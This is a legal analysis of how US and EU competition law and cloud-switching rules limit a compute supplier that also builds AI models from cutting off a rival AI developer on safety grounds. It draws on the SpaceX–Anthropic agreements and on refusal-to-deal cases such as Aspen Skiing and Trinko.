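# Competition law and cloud-switching rules as limits on cutting off AI customers

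## Why AI developers can be cut off by suppliers that compete with them

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, limits what powerful companies may do to their rivals. It sometimes also limits their freedom to stop supplying those rivals. This matters for artificial intelligence because frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, rent much of their computing power, often from companies that sell competing models. Such a supplier might come to believe that a customer's model or training run is dangerous and stop serving the customer. The supplier will say it acted for safety, and the customer may reply that safety was a pretext for weakening a competitor.

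A cutoff is a supplier's decision to stop a customer's access to computing power, a platform or a model, either by suspending service while the contract continues or by terminating the contract. A supplier is vertically integrated when it sells an input, such as computing power, and also competes with the customers who buy it.

### What a frontier developer rents

Training adjusts the billions or trillions of numbers inside a model until its outputs improve. A large run spreads this work over many thousands of specialised chips that constantly exchange results, so a developer needs more than chips. The fullest public description of the trade is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). This staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US agencies that enforce competition law, lists data centres, fast networks between servers, cooling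 and large amounts of power among the requirements. After training, the developer needs more of the same equipment to answer users' requests (inference). A cutoff can therefore stop work on the next model, take the current one offline, or both.

A training run is awkward to move once it has started, but a sudden stop need not destroy the work. Developers periodically save copies of the partly trained model and can restart from the latest one if they can still reach the storage that holds it. It is harder to find another cluster of similar size that is free when they need it. In 2023 developers reported waiting months to rent AI chips from the major clouds, and in 2024 both Microsoft and Amazon told investors that demand exceeded their AI capacity. SpaceX was still describing a shortage in June 2026.

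Programs that drive AI chips are often specific to one type of chip, so a developer that moves from Amazon's Trainium chips to Nvidia's has to rewrite part of its code. It may also have to pay to move its stored data. Even a planned move with the new supplier's help can be slow. According to FTC staff, OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes in its public code suggest that it was still migrating 17 months later. Even a company that owns its data centres can struggle to make them work together. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relayed a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into transmission delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link its Colossus 1 data centre to its others.

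### Suppliers with models of their own

The three largest clouds are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. All three parent companies also develop AI models, as the FTC noted when it released the staff report. SpaceX joined them in February 2026, when it absorbed xAI, which develops the Grok models. It now trains Grok and rents out computing power from the same group of data centres.

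Cloud providers also invest in their customers. The FTC staff studied three such partnerships, using public reporting and documents that it compelled the five companies to produce up to September 2024. The publicly reported terms were as follows.

| Partnership | Investment | Developer's commitment to spend on the cloud | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" | Microsoft is OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider |
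| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion | Amazon's shares carry no votes |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion | Google's shares carry no votes |

Much of the money comes back to the investor as cloud revenue, an arrangement the staff call circular spending. At least one contract effectively barred the developer from releasing a model through its own service before the model reached the partner's cloud. Several restricted how the developer could share the benefits of the partnership with other clouds. The suppliers also received usage figures, financial information and, in some cases, information about the developer's technology. This matters for a safety cutoff because a supplier that knows its customer well is better placed both to notice a dangerous model and to know how much the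 model threatens its own sales. In one internal document, a cloud company wrote that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" the cloud.

An equity stake gives a supplier a reason to keep its partner in business, but it may make the supplier less willing to serve other developers. The staff raised the possibility that a cloud provider would limit those developers' computing power, but did not find that any had done so. They also stated that the report does not assess whether the partnerships are legal or how they affect competition. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, supported the report only in part. Later that year, *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), by the law firm Troutman, called the report's significance uncertain. The report is best read as a record of contract terms, and it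 is already becoming outdated because Microsoft loosened its exclusive arrangement with OpenAI within days of publication.

The sums have since become much larger. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that in November 2025 Microsoft committed up to $5 billion and Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Azure. It also lists a further $5 billion from Amazon in April 2026, with up to $20 billion more to follow. That same month, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion to AWS over ten years, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Ownership without votes has continued, at least in part. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners".

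Anthropic has deliberately spread its purchases across several suppliers. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* counts Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX among them. This limits the harm if one stops supplying Anthropic, but it does less to reduce Anthropic's dependence on rivals, because all four companies have their own models. A smaller developer with one supplier would be far more exposed to a cutoff.

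### What the contracts allow

The large cloud providers' standard terms give them wide powers to suspend or drop customers. In 2025, AWS could end a customer's agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice. It could also suspend a customer immediately, on giving notice, if the customer's use posed a security risk to the service or a third party, or could expose AWS to liability. Google Cloud could also end an agreement on 30 days' notice. If a customer broke its acceptable use policy, Google gave the customer 24 hours to correct the problem before suspending service, but it could act at once where it reasonably thought this necessary to protect its systems or other customers. Microsoft's customer agreement, which covers Azure, required 60 days' notice for termination without cause and allowed suspension while a customer was in material breach. The companies revise these terms fairly often,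 so the periods need checking against the current version.

None of those grounds specifically covers a dangerous training run. A supplier worried about one would have to rely on terms about security risk, liability or acceptable use, or else give ordinary notice and wait. The standard terms also may not bind a frontier developer, since a customer spending billions negotiates its own contract and usually keeps it confidential. The published version of the FTC staff report redacts many of the details. Securities filings are the main exception to this secrecy, which is why the agreement between SpaceX and Anthropic is so useful.

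### SpaceX and Anthropic

Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it would take all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that Elon Musk's companies had built to train Grok. Musk, who runs SpaceX, had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier, but now wrote on X that he had spent time with its senior staff and been impressed. He added, as quoted in Willison (2026), *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, that SpaceX would provide computing power to AI companies taking the right steps for humanity, but reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if a customer's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison guessed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

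Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that the announcement did not mention this right and that it was unclear whether the contract contained it. SpaceX soon disclosed more of the terms because it was about to sell shares to the public. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 1 June, describes agreements covering about 325,000 Nvidia chips across Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus II. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while capacity built up. After the first three months, either side could terminate on 90 days' notice. The initial version of the filing, which Willison (2026) quoted on 20 May, mentioned the 90 days' notice but not the initial three-month period.

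That description of the agreements has no term about harm to humanity, but in it SpaceX told investors that the structure still permitted it to reallocate the capacity to its own projects if it needed to. A few days earlier, in posts that appear in The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, Musk described a 180-day lease followed by the 90-day right. He said that SpaceX had asked for the short term and that if computing power became very scarce "we might need it back at some point". He also promised Anthropic a reasonable way out. SpaceX's filing gives three months rather than 180 days.

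Public filings include the price, the number of chips, the 90-day exit right and the possibility that SpaceX could take capacity back for its own use. The only public evidence of the safety condition is a post. The condition may also be in the contract, but outsiders cannot check, because SpaceX took the position that it did not have to file the agreements. In a letter to the US securities regulator, quoted in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX argued that either party could use the exit right "without adverse contractual consequences" and that it could easily find other customers for the capacity given the shortage. That argument was about disclosure, but the same shortage makes it hard for Anthropic to replace the capacity if SpaceX cuts it off.

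The terms then changed. According to passages of Anthropic's October filing quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, the company agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) also reported the $120.5 billion total. Neither side may cancel during opening periods that end in January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. After that, the 90 days' notice applies again. As of early December 2026, SpaceX therefore cannot cancel on notice, and it could leave in April 2027 at the earliest. A cutoff before then would need some other ground, such as a breach by Anthropic or an unpublished safety clause.

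SpaceX would also lose a lot of revenue by cutting off a large AI customer. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two companies now bring in more than half of SpaceX's income. This is some evidence that SpaceX wouldn't cut either of them off lightly, although it would lose less if another tenant was waiting. If SpaceX did cut one off and cited safety, giving up billions could help it in court by making that reason look sincere. But it could also suggest that SpaceX expected to earn the money back by weakening a rival, and US courts have had to distinguish between these motives before.

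Within one month, Musk gave a safety reason in his posts for taking the computers back, and then a commercial one. This is awkward for SpaceX because, if it ever did take them back, Anthropic's lawyers would show both posts to the judge.

### Why the contract does not settle the matter

If SpaceX cut Anthropic off after the 90 days and followed its contract exactly, Anthropic would have no claim for breach, but it could still have one under competition law. That claim would depend on how much power the supplier has in the market and how the cutoff affects competition there. Conversely, a supplier with little market power may break its contract and owe damages without violating competition law. Three bodies of law are relevant.

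United States antitrust law rests mainly on the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 2 forbids a company to gain or keep monopoly power by improper means. Monopoly power is the power to control prices or exclude competition in a defined market. Section 1 covers agreements between companies when those agreements unreasonably restrain trade. A refusal to deal, in which a company decides on its own not to supply a rival, is usually lawful, with narrow exceptions.

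European Union competition law is divided similarly. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements, and Article 102 forbids companies to abuse a dominant position, meaning enough economic strength to act largely independently of competitors, customers and consumers. EU courts have been more willing than American courts to find that a dominant company must keep supplying a customer, but they also let the company argue that it had an objective justification, meaning that its conduct was necessary for a legitimate aim or produced benefits that outweigh the harm.

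The EU also has rules that apply without proof of abuse. The Data Act gives cloud customers rights to change provider, whatever the provider's market share, and the Digital Markets Act imposes duties on gatekeepers, the large platforms that the European Commission designates under it. Legislators wrote the switching rules for customers who want to leave a provider but can't, so the rules fit less well when the provider cuts the customer off.

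### A test case

Cloud C rents out computing power and sells its own frontier model. Developer L, which competes with C in selling models, is partway through a large training run on C's chips. C concludes that the run is producing something dangerous and stops it. L says C is using the danger as an excuse to win customers who would have gone to L.

C can cut L off by stopping the run the same night or by giving the notice set out in the contract. An immediate stop does the most damage to L, particularly if L cannot copy its half-trained model out of C's storage. But giving notice weakens C's argument, because if the run is as dangerous as C says, it is hard to explain why C let it continue for another 90 days. As a middle course, C could suspend the run and keep L's data safe while somebody examines the model.

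C may cut L off on its own or together with other suppliers. If C acts alone, L can move its run, and the danger with it, to another cloud that has room. A joint refusal, which would be an agreement among competitors, would prevent that move. A supplier worried about safety would want this, but blocking the move would also do far more harm to L if the worry was mistaken or invented.

C may rely on its own judgement or on a public standard. In the first case, a few of C's executives look at L's usage data and decide. In the second, C published its threshold a year earlier, an outside evaluator found that L's model crossed it, and C holds its own models to the same test.

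Last, L may be in the United States or the European Union. Its location affects which authority it would complain to and whether it has the EU's switching rights, but a single cutoff can fall under both systems if it affects competition in both places.

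## When a compute supplier has enough market power for antitrust law to apply

If Cloud C is small enough, it can cut off Developer L for any reason, even to hurt a rival, without breaking the competition rules on companies that act alone. The American rules apply only if C has monopoly power or a dangerous probability of gaining it, and the EU rules only if C has a dominant position. A judge who finds that C falls below these thresholds can dismiss L's claim without deciding whether the safety concern was real.

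A court usually starts measuring C's power by defining the market, the group of products that customers treat as substitutes. It then looks at C's position in that market. L will argue for a narrow market, in which C looks large, and C will argue for a broad one.

### Share thresholds in the European Union

The European Commission, which enforces competition law at EU level, adopted the most recent account of the EU approach, *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty*, on 3 September 2026. According to the Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU*, these are its first guidelines on how dominant companies unlawfully exclude rivals, and it then withdrew its 2009 guidance on enforcement priorities.

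The Guidelines, which are not legislation, mostly summarise what the EU courts have decided. Where the courts have not ruled, the Commission gives its own view, which the courts may later reject. National courts and competition authorities may use the Guidelines but do not have to follow them. The Commission can depart from them in a particular case if it gives reasons that are compatible with equal treatment. They are therefore a good guide to how the Commission would look at a cutoff, but a weaker one to what a national judge would do if L sued C directly.

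Under the Guidelines, a share of 50 percent or more, held over a sustained period, is by itself evidence of dominance except in exceptional circumstances. Below 50 percent, other factors matter more, such as the number and strength of competitors. Below 40 percent, dominance is "generally unlikely" but possible, for example if customers are "generally dependent" on the company or its competitors "face serious capacity limitations" (paragraph 24).

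The Commission also considers how easily competitors could enter the market or expand, and whether customers have enough buying power to restrain the supplier. A company can be dominant without being profitable, so a supplier could be dominant even if heavy spending on data centres left it without a profit.

### Share levels in the United States

American courts usually require a larger market share. In *United States v. Aluminum Company of America* (1945), Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90 percent of a market was enough for a monopoly, 60 or 64 percent was doubtful, and 33 percent was certainly too little. Courts today rarely find monopoly power below 50 percent. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the home states of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, has said that courts generally require 65 percent for an initial showing of market power.

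A claim of attempted monopolisation can succeed at a lower market share, but the customer must also prove that the supplier specifically intended to gain a monopoly. In *Rebel Oil v. Atlantic Richfield* (1995), the Ninth Circuit held that 44 percent could be enough for an attempt claim if new companies could not easily enter and existing competitors could not expand. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and neighbouring states, presumes that an attempt claim fails when the share is below 30 percent.

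L could also try to prove monopoly power directly, by showing that C restricted output and so raised prices. This would be difficult during a chip shortage, because prices rise in a shortage whether or not any supplier is holding capacity back.

### Cloud companies' shares

No cloud company is near these levels in the market as analysts usually measure it. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's figures for worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. AWS had 26 percent, Microsoft 19 percent, Google 16 percent, SpaceX 3 percent, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, 2 percent. At the end of 2025, AWS had 28 percent, Microsoft 21 percent and Google 14 percent, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*.

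On these figures, all five companies fall well short of monopoly power, and even AWS is 14 percentage points below the level at which the Commission starts to consider dominance a serious possibility. Neither designation as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act nor the UK competition authority's finding that AWS and Microsoft have significant market power would prove dominance under Article 102. Gatekeeper designation rests on separate criteria, and the UK finding concerned customers in the United Kingdom.

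The figures depend heavily on what the analyst counts. Synergy includes software platforms and privately hosted clouds as well as rented servers and storage. The plaintiff in a lawsuit against AWS, discussed below, used a narrower measure and put AWS's 2022 share at 40 percent. Synergy's totals are worldwide, but a court might decide that the relevant market is Europe or the United States.

L might argue instead that AWS, Microsoft and Google are dominant together, since they receive 61 percent of spending. EU law recognises collective dominance where companies act on the market as a single entity, either because of links between them or because they tacitly coordinate. But Google gained three percentage points of market share in the year to the third quarter of 2026 while AWS lost three, and the shares of coordinating companies would normally be more stable. L would be even less likely to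 succeed in the United States, where courts have mostly rejected shared monopoly claims.

### Whether the chip shortage triggers the exception

L's better argument in the EU relies on the shortage. If C's competitors have already rented out nearly all their AI chips, they could not take on a customer who left C, so C could raise its prices or drop L without losing business to them. Dominance means that kind of independence, and paragraph 24 expressly mentions competitors that are short of capacity. Haranas and Martin wrote in June 2026 that businesses' demand for AI chips far exceeded supply (*As Neocloud GPU Demand Surges, Partners Are Winning AI Deals*).

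This argument is too broad. If all suppliers are at full capacity, even one with 2 percent of the market can drop a customer without fear of its competitors, and it would be odd to call every supplier dominant. C may be short of chips itself. The exception makes more sense when competitors cannot expand but the accused company can.

The judgments that the Commission cites for the exception also involved companies with larger shares than AWS and much larger shares than Google. In one, British Airways' share had fallen to just under 40 percent, but travel agents could not do without the airline. In the other, about the Danish farm supply cooperative DLG, the Court of Justice accepted that a company with 32 or 36 percent might be dominant, depending on its competitors, but said that shares of that size did not prove it.

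L's own dependence on C would also not be enough, because the Commission refers to customers who are *generally* dependent. The shortage may not last. Total cloud spending grew by 55 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so suppliers must be adding a great deal of capacity. Stevens (2026), in *Neocloud demand shifts as AI startups prioritize burst capacity*, found that some startups renting from CoreWeave now care more about response times and short bursts of capacity than about chip supply. Unlike a frontier developer, however, these startups do not need thousands of chips for months. A shortage could strengthen a case against a supplier that already had 35 or 40 percent of some market, but it probably could not create one against a supplier with 16 percent of all cloud spending.

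### A market for large training clusters

L's lawyers would therefore look for a market in which C's share is higher. Competition authorities often test a proposed market by asking whether a single company that controlled every product in it could profitably raise prices by 5 or 10 percent. If it couldn't, because too many customers would switch to substitutes, the market is too narrow and must include those substitutes.

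Large clusters could plausibly count as a separate market under this test. A developer in the middle of a frontier training run could not replace its cluster with ordinary cloud servers or with small groups of chips in different cities, so it would probably pay 10 percent more. If large clusters are a separate market, much of the spending that Synergy counts, such as a retailer's payments to host its website, would be irrelevant to C's share.

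C would reply that such a market still has many suppliers. AWS, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX all rent out large clusters, and some developers build their own data centres. SpaceX entered quickly, with computers it already had. C would also question the minimum cluster size used to define the market. C might have 45 percent of a market for clusters of at least 50,000 chips, but only 20 percent if the minimum were 10,000, and L would need a reason for its choice other than the larger share it gives C.

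The price test is also less reliable in a shortage. The Commission warns in a footnote that the test can make a market look wider than it is if prices are already above the competitive level, because customers who are paying too much will consider poor substitutes. L would argue that AI chip prices are already above that level. C would answer that high prices are normal in a competitive market when demand exceeds supply.

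Nobody publishes market shares for large clusters. The Commission can use measures other than revenue, most obviously the number of chips in clusters above a certain size, but suppliers treat much of that information as confidential. C is also uncertain of its own share, which might be 15 percent or 45 percent, and would need to estimate it before cutting L off.

### A market for one maker's chips

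Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and Amazon designs Trainium. Code written for one kind of chip does not run unchanged on another, so L could claim that the market consists only of TPUs, or only of Trainium chips. Under that definition, Google or Amazon, respectively, would have most or all of the market.

The weakness of this claim is that almost any company has 100 percent of the market for its own brand. Courts ask whether customers can choose something else, and a developer choosing chips for its next model can compare TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's products. Anthropic uses all three. Rewriting code slows switching, but its cost may be a fairly small part of total spending for a company that spends billions on computing power.

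The claim becomes stronger once a training run has started. L cannot then change chips without losing weeks or months, so the chips it could have chosen a year ago are no longer practical substitutes. But this argument depends on L having already committed itself, and American courts apply separate rules to that situation.

### Customers who are already locked in

Those rules come from *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992). Kodak competed with other photocopier manufacturers, and independent companies repaired some of its machines. Kodak then stopped selling spare parts to those companies. It argued that it could not have monopoly power over parts and repairs, because customers who felt exploited would buy another make of copier.

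The US Supreme Court refused to accept this without a trial. It reasoned that customers who already owned an expensive Kodak machine might put up with higher repair prices rather than replace it, and that new customers might not be able to predict what repairs would cost over the machine's life. A company could therefore face competition for new customers and still have monopoly power over existing ones.

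Replace the copier with a half-finished training run, and the theory appears to suit L well. Lower courts have narrowed it a great deal since 1992, however, mainly by refusing to help customers who knew about the restriction when they signed up. In *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), the Ninth Circuit set out four things that a plaintiff must show to establish a market limited to one company's brand:

1. Customers generally did not know about the restriction when they made their first purchase.
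2. Significant information costs prevented them from estimating the full cost over time.
3. Switching would cost them a significant amount, in money or otherwise.
4. The proposed market is consistent with the ordinary rules on which products are substitutes.

A federal court in Washington State applied this test to Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025. The plaintiff, Subspace, ran a network that reduced delays in internet traffic, and its largest customer was Epic Games, which hosted the video game *Fortnite* on AWS. Subspace said that AWS refused to let it connect in new regions, steered Epic towards a competing AWS product and eventually drove Subspace out of business. A&O Shearman's *Washington Court Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against Cloud Computing Company* (2026) describes two markets in the complaint: cloud computing as a whole, and services that reduce delays for websites hosted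 on AWS.

Judge Tana Lin rejected the market limited to AWS. She accepted that customers would face significant switching costs, but she found that Subspace had not adequately alleged that information costs kept them from estimating what AWS would cost them over time. Subspace had also failed to show why services for other clouds fell outside the market. A&O Shearman's summary lists the first requirement among the failures, but Judge Lin accepted Subspace's allegations on that point in her order. High switching costs, the part of the test that L could prove most easily, were not enough in this case.

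The reason the claim about cloud computing as a whole failed matters more to AI developers. Subspace alleged that AWS had 40 percent of this market and was attempting to monopolise it. Judge Lin held that a 40 percent share was not enough without an adequate allegation that other cloud companies would be unable to expand. She also found that Subspace had not adequately alleged a specific intent to monopolise. In a chip shortage, L could allege much more convincingly than Subspace did that C's rivals would be unable to expand. L would still need to identify a market in which C had a share of around 40 percent, and it would need evidence of intent.

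The ruling came at an early stage and does not bind other courts. Judge Lin let Subspace amend its complaint, and it did so the following month, according to MLex's *Subspace files third amended US antitrust complaint against Amazon Web Services* (2026).

A frontier developer would have trouble meeting the first two parts of the test, because it is a sophisticated buyer whose lawyers read the contract. If the contract lets the supplier leave on 90 days' notice, the developer can hardly claim it did not know. It would have a better case if C introduced a new safety rule mid-contract and used it to stop the run, since Kodak also changed its policy after customers had bought their machines. A supplier that wants the option to cut off dangerous training runs can reduce this risk by putting the conditions for a cutoff in the contract from the start.

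The EU rules on locked-in customers are more favourable to L in one respect. A US plaintiff needs all four of its points to establish the market. The Commission also lists four conditions, among them that customers can make an informed choice at the outset and that enough of them would go elsewhere within a reasonable time if the supplier exploited its existing customers. But competition for new customers rules out dominance over existing ones only if all four conditions hold, so L can keep the question of dominance open by showing that one fails. Even then, L would have to prove dominance on the other evidence. It would also have to explain how these rules, which the Commission wrote for spare parts and similar products that go with a durable purchase, apply to a customer who rents the same service throughout.

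### Applying this to Cloud C

Suppose first that C is one of the three largest clouds. Its share of all cloud spending is almost certainly too small to make it a monopolist in the United States, and it is probably not dominant in the EU either. It would have more reason to worry if it had an unusually large share of the clusters that can train a frontier model, particularly if L's code also ran only on C's own chips. A large cloud should get an economist's estimate of that share in advance, since it will not have time to get one after it discovers a dangerous run.

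If C is a smaller company that rents out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, it is very likely outside these rules. CoreWeave receives only 2 percent of cloud spending. It mostly rents out Nvidia chips, which L can also get from other suppliers, so an argument based on one maker's chips would not work against it. CoreWeave also does not sell a frontier model, so it is harder to argue that it wanted to remove a competitor.

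SpaceX has a competing model, but a motive to harm a rival does not give a company market power. It has 3 percent of cloud spending, so it is probably outside the rules too. The main doubt is its share of large clusters, because its agreements with Anthropic are so large. The exit terms are in Anthropic's contract, so Anthropic would find it hard to claim that they surprised it. Anthropic also has some bargaining power because it is a very large customer with other suppliers. The Commission treats buying power as a restraint on a supplier only if customers can quickly switch, bring in a new supplier or supply themselves, or can credibly threaten to. The chip shortage makes a quick switch less credible.

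A supplier that is not dominant still has to consider national law in Europe. EU law lets member states apply stricter rules to companies acting alone, and Germany does so. Section 20 of the German Competition Act forbids a company from unfairly hindering a business that depends on it, if that business has no sufficient and reasonable alternative and there is a clear imbalance of power between the two. L's own situation counts under this rule, even if most of C's customers could leave easily. A small German developer halfway through a training run might therefore have a claim against a supplier with only 3 percent of the market. Anthropic would find it harder to prove such an imbalance against SpaceX, because SpaceX depends on Anthropic for so much of its revenue.

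## Refusal to deal in United States law

In the United States, even a monopolist may usually choose its customers. The rule comes from *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), in which the government prosecuted a soap maker for telling dealers what prices to charge and refusing to supply those who charged less. The Supreme Court ruled for the company, holding that a private manufacturer may decide for itself whom to deal with and "may announce in advance the circumstances under which he will refuse to sell". Cloud C would be using this right if it published a danger threshold and later dropped a customer whose model crossed it.

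The Court limited the right to cases without "any purpose to create or maintain a monopoly". The charge against Colgate did not mention monopoly, so the Court did not have to explain what such a purpose is or how to prove it. It worked that out over the following decades, in cases about a newspaper, an electricity company and a ski resort.

### The newspaper and the electricity company

The *Lorain Journal* reached 99 percent of the families in its part of Ohio. When a radio station opened there, the paper stopped accepting local advertisements from merchants who also advertised on the radio. In *Lorain Journal Co. v. United States* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was an attempt to monopolise. According to the federal district court's earlier decision in *United States v. Lorain Journal Co.* (N.D. Ohio 1950), the paper told some merchants that the policy was meant to "protect"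 them, but it also refused an advertisement for staff at the station.

The *Journal* made its own customers choose between it and its rival. C would be doing something similar if it rented servers only to businesses that stopped using L's model. Courts are more lenient about a refusal without such a condition, such as simply cutting off L.

Otter Tail Power came closer to a plain refusal. It sold electricity to households in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas, 91 percent of the towns in its area. When its franchises in a few of them expired, the residents voted to set up municipal systems. Otter Tail refused to sell those towns wholesale power or to let its lines carry power they bought from others. Elbow Lake, Minnesota, had to build a generating plant, and Hankinson, North Dakota, gave up and renewed the franchise.

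In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Otter Tail had used its monopoly power illegally by refusing to supply wholesale power to towns that wanted to run their own electricity systems. An older U.S. Department of Justice report notes that no engineering problem prevented the company from supplying them. Otter Tail argued that being forced to connect to the towns' systems would threaten its ability to serve its other customers. The Court did not dismiss that concern in principle, but the trial judge had found that the evidence did not support the company's forecast. Three justices dissented on the refusals because they thought the federal power regulator should deal with them.

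### Aspen Skiing

*Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985) is the case that helps L most. Ski Co. owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains, and a smaller rival, Highlands, owned the fourth. For most seasons since 1962, competing owners had sold a joint six-day ticket and divided the money according to where people skied. In 1978 Ski Co. offered to continue only if Highlands took a fixed 12.5 percent, well below its usual share. A Ski Co. director later admitted that he had wanted to make an offer Highlands "could not accept".

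Highlands refused, and the joint ticket ended. Highlands then tried to build a replacement by buying Ski Co.'s lift tickets at full retail price. Ski Co. would not sell them, and one of its officials explained, "we will not support our competition." Highlands' share of Aspen skiing fell from 20.5 percent in the 1976–77 season to 11 percent four years later. A jury found that Highlands had lost $2.5 million. Private plaintiffs who win federal antitrust cases receive three times their losses, so the judgment was for $7.5 million.

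The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict. Ski Co. had turned away paying customers and could not offer a convincing business reason. It complained that nobody could count skiers accurately, although it counted them on its own mountains. It also said it did not want to associate itself with Highlands' inferior service, but it had little evidence for this, and elsewhere it sold joint tickets with companies it considered inferior. The jury could therefore conclude that Ski Co. had accepted a short-term loss to weaken its competitor in the long run.

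The trial judge had told the jury that a refusal was lawful if there were "valid business reasons" for it. Ski Co. lost because the jury did not believe its reasons. *Aspen Skiing* therefore does not rule out a safety cutoff by a monopolist, but the monopolist would have to persuade a jury that it had valid reasons.

### How *Trinko* narrowed the exception

Nineteen years later the Court made such claims much harder to win. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required Verizon, the local telephone monopolist in New York, to rent parts of its network to competitors. When Verizon failed to fill many of their orders, regulators made it pay $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to the competitors. A law firm that bought telephone service from AT&T, one of those competitors, then sued Verizon under section 2 of the Sherman Act.

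The U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004) rejected the claim and described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the opinion, pointed to several differences:

- Ski Co. had cooperated with Highlands voluntarily, so the arrangement was presumably profitable. Verizon had shared its network only because the law required it, so its conduct revealed little about its motives.
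- Ski Co. had turned down its own retail price. Verizon was reluctant to sell at a regulated price based on cost, which any company might dislike.
- Ski Co. and Otter Tail had refused to supply something that they already sold to others. Verizon had never offered the parts of its network to the public.

The Court also saw little need for antitrust law where regulators were already punishing the conduct. The other three justices agreed that Verizon should win, but only because they thought AT&T, not its customer, was the proper plaintiff.

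C's position is much closer to Ski Co.'s than to Verizon's. C voluntarily rented the cluster to L at a price it had agreed to, and it also rents clusters to other developers. The United States has no regulator that decides which developers get computing power, so C could not argue, as Verizon could, that another authority was already dealing with the problem.

L might also call C's cluster an essential facility, a term some lower courts have used for something that a monopolist controls and a competitor cannot do without. According to *How Antitrust and Unfair Competition Laws Affect Platform Providers' Relationships With ISVs*, by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, the plaintiff must show that a monopolist controls the facility and has denied access to it, that the competitor cannot duplicate it, and that providing access is feasible. The Supreme Court said in *Trinko* that it had never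 recognised this doctrine, though it did not reject it outright. L would struggle to show that it cannot duplicate C's cluster while several other companies rent out clusters.

### The test that courts use now

Lower courts have since turned the facts of *Aspen Skiing* into requirements. A plaintiff who has proved monopoly power must usually also show that:

1. The monopolist had dealt with its rival voluntarily and at a profit.
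2. It gave up short-term profit by ending that relationship.
3. It had no sensible reason for accepting the loss except the profit it would make once the rival was weaker.

The Ninth Circuit adds that the monopolist must still be selling the same product to similar customers.

The Tenth Circuit decided *Novell v. Microsoft Corporation* (2013) on the requirement to prove lost profit. While Microsoft was developing Windows 95, it gave other software companies information that would let their programs use some of the new system's features. In October 1994 it decided to withhold that information. Bill Gates, then chief executive, wrote in an email that doing so would give Microsoft's own Office programs "a real advantage". Novell, which owned the word processor WordPerfect, took until May 1996 to release its programs for Windows 95, nine months after the system went on sale.

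The jury could not agree. Eleven of the twelve jurors wanted to find Microsoft liable, according to a commentary on JD Supra. The trial judge ruled for Microsoft, and the Tenth Circuit agreed in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice. Novell needed evidence that Microsoft had sacrificed short-term profits in a way that was "irrational but for its tendency to harm competition" (Justia, *Novell, Inc. v. Microsoft Corporation*, 2013), but it had none. Microsoft may have made Windows slightly less attractive by withholding the information, but it expected to gain more from Office.

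Microsoft won despite Gates's email saying that he wanted to hold back competitors. An anticompetitive motive therefore does little to establish liability unless the company also sacrificed profits. The American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, asked the Tenth Circuit to reconsider. It objected to requiring proof of sacrifice in every claim, since Microsoft could then excuse harm in the market for operating systems by pointing to its profits from Office.

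*FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020) is the leading case in the Ninth Circuit. Qualcomm makes modem chips and owns patents that every phone maker needs. It licensed them to phone makers but refused to license rival chip makers, and a trial judge held that antitrust law required it to do so. On appeal, even the FTC conceded that the judge had been wrong to rely on *Aspen Skiing*. The Ninth Circuit found that Qualcomm had not ended an earlier practice of licensing rivals, that it earned more in both the short and long term by licensing phone makers, and that it treated all its chip rivals alike.

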